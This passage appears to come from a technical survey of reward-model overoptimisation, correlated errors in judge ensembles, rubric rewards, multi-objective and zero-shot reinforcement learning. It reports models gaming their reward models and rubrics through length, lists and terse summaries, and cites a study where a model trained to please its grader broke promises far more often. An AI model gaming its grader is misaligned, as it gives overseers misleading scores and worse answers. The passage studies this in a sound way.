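| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

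The choice of ensemble hardly mattered when the penalty was strong. When it was weak, the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble lost nearly all of their gains, while the pretraining ensemble kept most of its gains. These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons and could share the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare the replies.

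### Faults that no ensemble removed

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the trained models' writing had changed. They found five changes that even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds didn't prevent:

- The share of helpful replies containing a list rose from about 8 per cent in the training data to about 50 per cent.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
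- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the numbers.

The news summaries show how a simple strategy can earn a high score from every reward model at once. The models scored summaries on whether they contradicted the article, and a summary that makes very few claims has few chances to do so. Ensembles helped least on this task, and it made little difference which seeds varied between members.

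The Reddit summaries probably got longer because people had preferred slightly longer ones in the training data. Suppose all the comparisons are between summaries of 20 to 40 words, and five reward models each learn that ten extra words are worth about 0.1 points. Nothing in the data shows where this stops being true, so all five may score a 240-word summary about two points above a 40-word one. Because their scores would be close together, a penalty for disagreement would have almost no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

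They measured changes in style but didn't ask people whether the changes bothered them. A list is sometimes the clearest answer, but lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies in the training data, so the comparisons gave no reason to use six times as many.

### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the error remains after averaging. They use "judge" for any model that scores responses, which includes both reward models and language models that a developer prompts to grade answers. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the mean error is then

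$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

With independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/J$. The ensemble is therefore worth

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Judges | Variance of the mean error | Equivalent independent judges |
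|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.98 |

However many judges the developer adds, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, which is 0.5 here, so the ensemble never does better than two independent judges would.

Recent measurements on language models that grade answers give similarly low numbers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by prompting each of five small open-weight models in two ways. The correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each agreed with the trusted labels 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges, and they made the same mistake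 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how difficult the weaker judges found the questions hardly changed the correlation between the strong judges' errors, and Hossain and colleagues did not identify its cause.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was worth 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

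Which differences between judges help is less clear. Changing only the seed adds little, consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' results. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model with different seeds, the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using models from different families helped in *SynthAVE* (2026), where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, although 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 independent judges. But Hossain and colleagues found this benefit on one dataset and not on another, so a developer can't assume that judges from different companies make different mistakes.

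A panel whose errors are more independent isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six strong ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.88 independent judges to 3.83. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, but a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3 per cent of the time. On a second dataset, where the strong judges had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best.

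### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ that is particular to judge $j$. If these parts are independent of one another,

$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\text{Var}(c)+\frac{\text{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u_j),$$

where the disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The shared part affects the mean error at full strength but doesn't affect disagreement at all, because it moves every score by the same amount.

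The table compares three ensembles of five judges. Each judge's error has a total variance of 1 in all of them.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the mean error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The ensemble whose members disagree least has the least reliable mean. A variance penalty can still lower the score of a response that one judge badly overrates, but it acts only on errors that averaging already reduces.

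A cleverer statistic wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose five judges all give a long answer 3 points and a short answer 1 point. The long answer may really be two points better. Or the answers may be equally good, with every judge giving two extra points for length. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing that a program calculates from them can tell the cases apart. In general, if $q$ is the true quality of a response and $h$ is any function of the response that averages zero, the scores stay the same when

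$$q\to q+h\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_j\to e_j-h\ \text{ for every judge } j.$$

Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring a shared error takes either evidence from outside the ensemble or extra assumptions about how the errors arise.

They also tested whether disagreement is a good way to choose training prompts. Over three pairs of training runs, choosing the prompts with the most disagreement gave slightly higher scores from a separate judge than choosing at random. The average difference was 0.023 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.023 to 0.069), so three pairs were too few to show whether the method helps.

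### How much a search can exploit

The variance describes errors on typical responses, but best-of-$n$ sampling looks for the response with the highest score, which is often one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much this search can inflate the score. Let $z_k$ be the ensemble's mean error on the $k$-th of $K$ candidate responses. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$. For any positive number $t$,

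$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big]\;\le\;\frac1t\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_k}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{t}+\frac{t v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The selected response's error can't be larger than the largest error among the candidates, so this also limits how much the ensemble overrates that response on average. The formula leaves out any constant that the judges add to the scores of all responses to a prompt, because it can't change which response is selected.

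For five judges with a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 0.6 and the limit is 2.04 points with 32 candidates and 2.88 with 1,024. With 32 candidates, adding an unlimited number of similar judges would lower the limit only to 1.86, while the limit for five independent judges would be 1.18.

The search may also miss a better response. Suppose it selects response $s$ when the best one was $b$. Since $s$ had the higher score, $q_s+z_s\ge q_b+z_b$, and therefore

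$$q_b-q_s\;\le\;z_s-z_b.$$

The right-hand side is at most the difference between the highest and lowest errors, so the average loss of quality is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$. This limit is very loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, and the loss never exceeded 12 per cent of the limit. The amount by which the ensemble overrated the selected response reached 56 per cent of its own limit.

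The assumption about large errors is harder to justify when a language model trains on the scores. Training can move the model towards responses on which the judges' errors are much larger than before, and the limit then no longer applies. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. The model broke a promise 87 per cent of the time after further training on documents that described its grader as rewarding task completion, compared with 9 per cent when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty.

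### Checking the judges against outside evidence

Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks answers or a reward model that isn't in the ensemble, an anchor. An anchor's own errors can look like an error that the judges share. If an anchor rates a response one point too low, every judge seems to rate it one point too high. In a simulation where the true variance of the judges' mean error was 0.625, measuring it against an anchor whose own errors had a variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626.

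Their remedy uses two anchors, with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The program subtracts each anchor's rating from the ensemble's mean score and multiplies the two differences. If all the errors average zero and neither anchor's errors are correlated with the other's or with the ensemble's,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big]=\text{Var}(\bar e).$$

In the same simulation, this gave 0.623.

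The remedy fails if the anchors have the same fault as the judges. Suppose the variance of the mean error is 0.6, and 0.5 of it comes from overrating long answers. If both anchors overrate long answers in the same way, this error cancels out of both differences and the estimate is only 0.1. Two reward models are therefore a risky choice of anchors, even if they come from different families. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models based on Llama and Mistral and found that the correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They think the remedy is most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an answer checker and a reward model.

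In a test of this combination on GSM8K with 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. For all 855 combinations of judges, combining rule and number of candidates, the resulting guarantee was no better than the limit set by the range of the scores alone. A useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs. It would also be most reliable on tasks where a program can check the answers, which are the tasks where developers least need reward models.

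Their other measurements on real models suggest that ensembles help a little. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low, because a single reward model served as the anchor and its errors would make the judges' errors look more alike. In another test, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, all generated by a very small language model that was right only about 3 per cent of the time. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and choosing by the mean of the five scores found a correct answer for 10 per cent of all the problems. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average for single reward models, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the other combining rules they tried, including the minimum and a variance-based weighting, was clearly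 better than the mean.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Another option is to penalise responses for being unlike familiar ones, whether or not the judges disagree about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-$n$ sampling with one reward model. They train a second, simpler network to predict the numbers that a response produces in the reward model's tenth layer. It learns only from typical responses, so it tends to predict badly when a response is unusual. The program subtracts this prediction error from the reward:

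$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $T$ stands for the reward model's numbers, $P$ for the predictions and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty.

The language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 responses to each problem. The second network trained only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the other two tests measure how well the penalty carries over to different problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the program chose from all 512 responses.

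| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent accuracy, then got worse as the number of candidates grew. The penalty prevented most of that fall. On the harder tests, choosing the most familiar response worked better than any method that used the reward model.

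The features have to be meaningful. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those from a random network, the best accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates fell from 81.0 to 74.9 per cent. Random features had also given unreliable protection in SafeLife. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse, apparently because it could predict the features of unusual responses too.

Some of the improvement probably comes from formatting. The prompts specified a format for the final answer, and in Yu and colleagues' examples the reward model gave high scores to wrong answers that ignored it. The penalty favoured responses in the usual format, which would help even if it detected nothing else. The main results also come from only one small language model and one older reward model. Yu and colleagues think ensembles need too many resources and didn't test one, so their experiments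 don't show whether the penalty works better than an ensemble.

They also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting with linear rewards and responses that follow a bell curve. As the number of candidates grows, ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling keeps losing a fixed share of the best available reward, while the share lost with the penalty shrinks to zero. But the proof assumes that the true reward depends only on features for which the learned reward is already correct, so it excludes cases where something unfamiliar is valuable. The penalty can rule out an unusually good response along with the bad ones, just as the cautious robot in Lavaland avoided the pot of gold.

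The penalty can also miss faults that already appear in a small share of typical replies. It would probably catch a summary twice the normal length, because that is unusual. But if 8 per cent of typical replies contain a list, a single reply with a list looks familiar, and the penalty might do little to stop the share from rising to 50 per cent.

### Caution before further training

Developers can also try to be cautious earlier, by keeping a language model close to its starting point before they train it on a reward model's scores. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can make later overoptimisation worse. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each version had a different value of $\beta$, the setting that controls how strongly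 training holds the model near its starting point. They then trained each version further on maths problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models.

They periodically compared how much the reward models' score and the share of correct answers had grown, each relative to its starting value. They measured damage by adding up the difference in growth over the periods when the reward models' score had grown more.

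| $\beta$ | Damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage increased with $\beta$, but three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs. The measure also looks unstable. The reward models' score was behind for most of training, and at the lowest $\beta$ the difference once reached −3 million, which suggests the program was dividing by a starting value very close to zero.

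Their explanation doesn't fit the results well. They propose that a high $\beta$ makes the model's responses less varied and less like the reward models' training data, so the reward models misjudge them. But the variety of the model's word choices was almost the same at all three values of $\beta$, and the proof in their appendix implies that this variety should increase with $\beta$. The responses at the highest $\beta$ were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than those at the lowest.

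The same $\beta$ also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later training, so the experiment can't show which stage caused the difference. Repeating it with several seeds and the same later penalty for every version would be a much better test of whether early caution does harm.

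## Preparing a policy for each objective in a family

A reward model ensemble combines several scores into one before training begins, so the developer has to decide in advance how much each score counts. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead keeps a separate total for each objective and learns a set of policies, so someone can pick one after seeing what each would achieve.

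### Keeping the rewards separate

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants electricity, water for farms and a low risk of floods. Engineers usually assign points to each of these, train an agent on the total, and adjust the points until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineers are making trade-offs that belong to the government or to the people around the lake. The engineers are also partly guessing, because doubling the points for electricity doesn't generally double the electricity. They may stop at the first acceptable policy and miss a much better one.

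In the multi-objective version, the reward at each step is a vector $\mathbf r_t$ with one entry per objective, so a policy's value is a vector too:

$$\mathbf V^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf r_t\Big].$$

A utility function $u$ converts this vector into a single number, $u(\mathbf V^\pi)$, that measures how well the policy suits a particular person. Training doesn't require knowing $u$, only assuming that it belongs to some family, such as all weighted sums. The learner then builds a policy coverage set for that family.

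Separate totals also make an agent's decisions easier to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. With a single reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then dispute the estimate or say that the risk to the dog was worth taking.

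### How a compromise can go missing

Suppose the reservoir's operator has three policies, each with a score for electricity and one for irrigation.

| Policy | Electricity | Irrigation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power first | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Farms first | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three policies are on it, because switching from any of them to another makes one objective worse. The front contains a best policy for anyone who prefers more of each objective, however they trade one off against another.

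A convex coverage set is often much smaller, because it needs to contain a best policy only for each weighted sum of the objectives. If electricity has weight $w$ and irrigation has weight $1-w$, the compromise always scores 4. The better of the other two policies scores the larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, which is at least 5. The compromise is not the best policy under any weighting, so the set leaves it out. But an operator who judges each policy by its worse objective would choose the compromise, because its lower score is 4 and the others' is 0.

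The operator could also toss a coin each year to choose between the two extreme policies. Both objectives would then average 5, which beats the compromise. Hayes and colleagues explain that such mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are enough for any utility function that increases with each objective, if people care about long-run averages. But for a farm that goes bankrupt after one year without water, each year's result matters, so the coin toss is worse than the compromise. Patients would probably object to random medicines for a similar reason. The learner therefore needs information about whether long-run averages or individual results matter before it can safely leave out compromises.

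### Finding the policies and choosing one

The Optimistic Linear Support algorithm finds a convex coverage set by training one policy at a time. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) describes how it chooses the weights for each policy. The algorithm starts with the extreme weightings, which put all the weight on one objective. For the reservoir, these give the power-first and farms-first policies. The best score available from these two policies is lowest at $w=0.5$, where the better policy changes from one to the other. Such a point is called a corner weight, and the algorithm trains its next policy there. If that policy scores 7 on both objectives, it is best for any $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and these two values become the next corner weights.

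The algorithm does not need to train at any weightings other than the corners. Each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against $w$, so the best achievable score is the maximum of many straight lines and can only bend upwards. Between two neighbouring corners, the best score found so far is a single straight line, so the gap between it and the best achievable score is largest at one of those corners. Once training at every corner brings no improvement, the set of policies is complete.

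An agent can also combine the policies it already has by taking, at each step, the action with the highest Q-value under any of them. The result is at least as good as the best single policy in the set. Alegre and colleagues tested this in Deep Sea Treasure, a gridworld in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Combining just three policies recovered every policy in the convex coverage set. If the set is incomplete, the combined policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

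$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_i\|\mathbf w-\mathbf w_i\|,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the reward vector, $\mathbf w$ is the person's weighting and the $\mathbf w_i$ are the weightings the agent trained on. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, $\phi_{\max}$ at 1 and the nearest training weighting 0.1 away, the shortfall is at most 2, when no policy can score more than 10.

If the finished set is small, people can look at every policy's scores. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues describe a method that gradually estimates the user's utility function from their comparisons of pairs of results. People can also set minimum standards. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) trains language models to maximise one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. In the reservoir example, if coin tosses are not allowed, maximising electricity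 while requiring at least 3 points for irrigation selects the compromise that every weighted sum missed.

### Serving people with different values

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach suits AI systems that serve people with different values. The system can switch to another policy without retraining when the user changes or changes their mind. They describe an agent that watches for signs that a person is displeased. When it detects them, it apologises, updates its estimate of the person's priorities and picks a new policy.

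For decisions that affect many people, each entry of the reward vector can be one person's satisfaction score. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining the scores. One rule sorts them from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. If the lowest gets all the weight, this rule becomes maximin over people. Another rule multiplies the scores together. If one person's scores are all ten times larger, every policy's product rises tenfold and the ranking of policies stays the same, so people can't gain influence by exaggerating in this way. The ranking still depends on where each person's zero lies, as it does under maximin.

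Most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. Vamplew and colleagues note that representing one well-known theory of basic human values would take ten objectives, and a system that treats each person as an objective could need far more. For large language models, they cite a method by Ramé and others that fine-tunes one copy of the model per objective, then averages the copies' weights in whatever proportions the user wants.

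A more basic limit is that the family contains only the objectives that somebody listed. Vamplew and colleagues require the list to cover everything any affected person considers relevant. Suppose nobody listed the fish downstream of the reservoir. The agent then learns every policy as if fish were worthless, and no weighting of electricity and irrigation can change that. One of the policies may happen to kill fewer fish, but nobody could identify it from the scores.

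### Written rubrics

Developers of language models now often list objectives in a rubric, a checklist of criteria for answering a particular prompt. Another language model judges whether an answer meets each one. When all the weights $w_k$ are positive, the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. This is a multi-objective reward with the weighting fixed before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five lesser criteria. An answer that never mentions the ambulance but meets the other five scores 10 out of 15. One that mentions it and meets two others scores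 9.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) calculates a weight for each criterion by having a language model compare the criteria in pairs and revising inconsistent comparisons. These weights worked better than equal ones, both for evaluating answers and for training. But the weights don't fully determine how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge can be right about every criterion and still separate good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score by 0.8 and meeting another raises it by 0.2, the first counts four times as much even with equal weights.

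Reweighting criteria cannot correct for a missing one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical rubrics with a fairly reliable judge, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92 per cent of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

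The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways an answer could be wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by training on rubrics with more penalties, and they ran each experiment only once. The panel also consists of language models, which may have their own faults.

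In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn each rubric into a set of sampled objectives by ignoring a random part of its criteria at every training step. They trained models with one judge and had a stronger judge score answers to different questions. Late in training, their largest model averaged 50.4 per cent on science questions when trained on full rubrics and 57.4 per cent when training ignored about half of the criteria. On medical questions, the figures were 28.2 and 30.1 per cent.

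Averaged over the random choices, the model still trains towards the same weighted sum. The difference is in the noise. Let $\delta_k$ be how much better an answer does on criterion $k$ than the average answer to the same prompt. If training ignores each criterion with probability $f$, the answer's total advantage has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

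When $f$ is one half, an advantage of 1 that comes from a single criterion has a variance of 0.25. If the same advantage is split equally across ten criteria, the variance is 0.025. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore much less reliable than the reward for a generally better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the cause.

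Dropping criteria during training has less effect when some of them are repeated. If three criteria cover the same thing, training drops all three only one time in eight, and dropping similar criteria together worked better. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was worse than dropping none, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that mattered. Concentrating on the criteria that best distinguished the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

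Dropout mostly slowed the decline in scores. On science questions, the model trained with full rubrics had peaked at 67.5 per cent, well above the dropout model's later average, so stopping training at that peak would have helped more than dropout did. But a developer would need the stronger judge to know when to stop.

### Training an agent before it has a task

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to prepare for a much larger family of objectives, ideally every possible reward function. The agent first learns how its world works without being given a task. It then receives a reward function and must produce a policy "without any further planning or learning" (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). To do this, it summarises the reward function in a short list of numbers, $z$, and follows a policy $\pi_z$ that it has already learned.

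One method uses successor features. It describes each state by a vector of features $\phi(s)$, and the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to collect:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=z\cdot\phi(s)$, the Q-value is $z\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$. Alegre and colleagues show that learning policies for such rewards is the same problem as multi-objective learning with one objective per feature, so a convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighting of the features.

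To find $z$ for a new reward, the agent looks at the rewards of a sample of states and fits the weights by least squares:

$$z=\big(\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\phi\,r].$$

Suppose a factory robot's two features are widgets and noise. Using the left machine leads to a total of 8 widgets and 3 units of noise, and using the right machine leads to 5 widgets and 1 unit of noise. If the fitted weights are 1 for widgets and −1 for noise, the left machine scores 5 and the right scores 4, so the robot goes left. If the noise weight is −2 instead, the scores are 2 and 3, so it goes right. In practice, the agent learns successor features for many values of $z$, because its later actions also depend on the reward.

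Forward-backward representations do not need features chosen in advance. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying these times by the rewards and adding them up gives the Q-value of any reward. But, as with relative reachability, the full table needs an entry for every pair of states, so the method approximates it with two shorter vectors:

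$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data. The Q-value of a reward $r$ under $\pi_z$ is then

$$\sum_{s'}M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r,\qquad z_r=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s').$$

During training, the agent learns a policy $\pi_z$ that always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. When a new reward arrives, the agent averages $B$ times the reward to get $z_r$ and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. If the approximation is exact, this policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value for the new reward, so it is optimal. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), forward-backward representations performed better than successor features across a wider range of settings in tests by Touati and others.

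With either method, the agent can respond only to differences that its features capture. If no feature distinguishes an intact calibration machine from a broken one, no value of $z$ can represent a preference for keeping it intact.

### Which random rewards to train on

Training without a task still involves rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the forward-backward method only "pseudo reward-free", because the agent has to practise on many values of $z$, each standing for a reward. Someone has to choose how to sample these values. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) asks which features and policies would be best on average for a given distribution of random rewards.

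He first proves that, for each $z$, the best policy is the one that maximises the average of all the rewards with that $z$. The same equivalence makes an averaging agent ignore uncertainty. With successor features and white noise, meaning an independent random reward at every state, this average is exactly $z\cdot\phi(s)$, so successor features implicitly assume white noise. Whatever the features leave out averages to zero, and the agent treats it as worthless.

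White noise resembles the per-state random rewards that served as a penalty in the 2019 gridworlds, except that here the agent learns to pursue them. Ollivier's other distributions are smoother or sparser:

| Random rewards | How to draw one | What the agent practises |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | an independent value for every state | finding high values that follow no pattern |
| Smooth noise | random values that tend to be similar one step apart | finding good regions |
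| Random goal | a reward at one random state and nothing elsewhere | reaching any given place |
| Scattered goals | several random states with positive or negative weights | seeking some places and avoiding others |

For smooth noise, the probability of a reward function is proportional to $\exp(-\|r\|^2/2)$, with

$$\|r\|^2=\mathbb E\big[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[r(s)^2\big],$$

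where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. A reward that is 1 everywhere has $\|r\|^2=\alpha$. One that alternates between 1 and −1 at every step has $4+\alpha$, which makes it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times less likely. Under white noise, the two are equally likely.

Smoothness broadens the agent's abilities less than one might expect. Ollivier analyses an agent that can reach any state and stay there, with a discount factor close to 1 and a single feature. For both white noise and smooth noise, the best feature is zero at all but two states, and the agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this earns about 0.56 per step on average, compared with 0 for settling in a random state. Smoothness affects only the choice of the two states, which should be far apart because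 nearby states have similar rewards.

Such an agent would be useless at reaching a goal anywhere else. If the only reward is at a third state, the feature is zero there, so $z$ is zero and gives the agent no information about where to go. Training on random goals avoids this problem because the features have to register a reward wherever it is. In a world with discrete states, even one feature can do this by taking a different value in each state. But values that only identify a single goal would not work for rewards spread over many states.

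Ollivier therefore suggests mixing the distributions. The average score over a mixture is a weighted average of the scores on its parts, so a program can alternate between training steps for noise and for goals. He argues that a mixture has the best chance of covering the unknown tasks, but says it is unclear how far mixing would prevent narrow skills. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test this.

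He also considers subtracting a penalty for how much the agent's score varies across rewards. Under white noise, the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each state. That sum is 1 for an agent that stays in one state and 0.25 for one that divides its time equally among four, so the penalty would make the agent spread its time across states.

### Transfer to unseen tasks

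Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, tested the usual way of drawing $z$, which makes every direction equally likely. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, this method is equivalent to Ollivier's white noise. They prove that, for a typical random $z$, the variance of the scores across policies is the total variance of the policies' feature totals divided by the number of features. If the total variance is 5, the variance of the scores is 0.1 with 50 features and 0.005 with 1,000. Most random rewards then give nearly the same score to everything the agent can do, so the agent has trouble telling good behaviour from bad.

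Their alternative derives rewards from recorded behaviour. A program picks a stretch of movement from the training data, adds up its discounted features and scales the sum to length 1, which gives the $z$ that rewards that stretch most highly. It repeats this many times, fits a probability distribution to the resulting $z$ vectors and draws the training rewards from that distribution.

The tests used three simulated bodies, a cheetah, a walker and a quadruped, with four tasks each, such as running, jumping or doing a flip. Bendib and colleagues compared uniform random rewards with rewards drawn from recorded behaviour across seven methods, including forward-backward representations. Rewards from recorded behaviour raised scores by an average of 20 per cent on tasks the agents hadn't trained on. With 750 or more features, agents trained on uniform random rewards almost completely failed as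 the cheetah and the walker, while the scores of agents trained on rewards from recorded behaviour fell much less. Mixing uniform random rewards back in lowered scores for almost every method.

Training on a broader range of random rewards therefore didn't prepare these agents for a broader range of tasks. The result doesn't rule out Ollivier's mixtures, which include goals as well as noise, but it suggests that adding arbitrary rewards can use up training without improving transfer. The test tasks were also ordinary movements of the kind the recorded data probably contained. Bendib and colleagues warn that their method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the data, so an agent would get little practice at satisfying a preference for such behaviour.

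Each agent also saw the rewards of 5,120 random states before every new task. A program can calculate these instantly from a formula, but a person with an unwritten preference would have to judge thousands of states.

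## When the sampled objectives cover what people care about

If somebody can state a preference, an agent with a prepared set of policies can switch to a policy that suits that preference. Whether the agent respects unstated preferences depends on how well the sampled objectives cover them. Coverage is easier to guarantee for an agent that does well on every sampled objective than for one that only remains able to do well on them.

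### Doing well on every sampled reward

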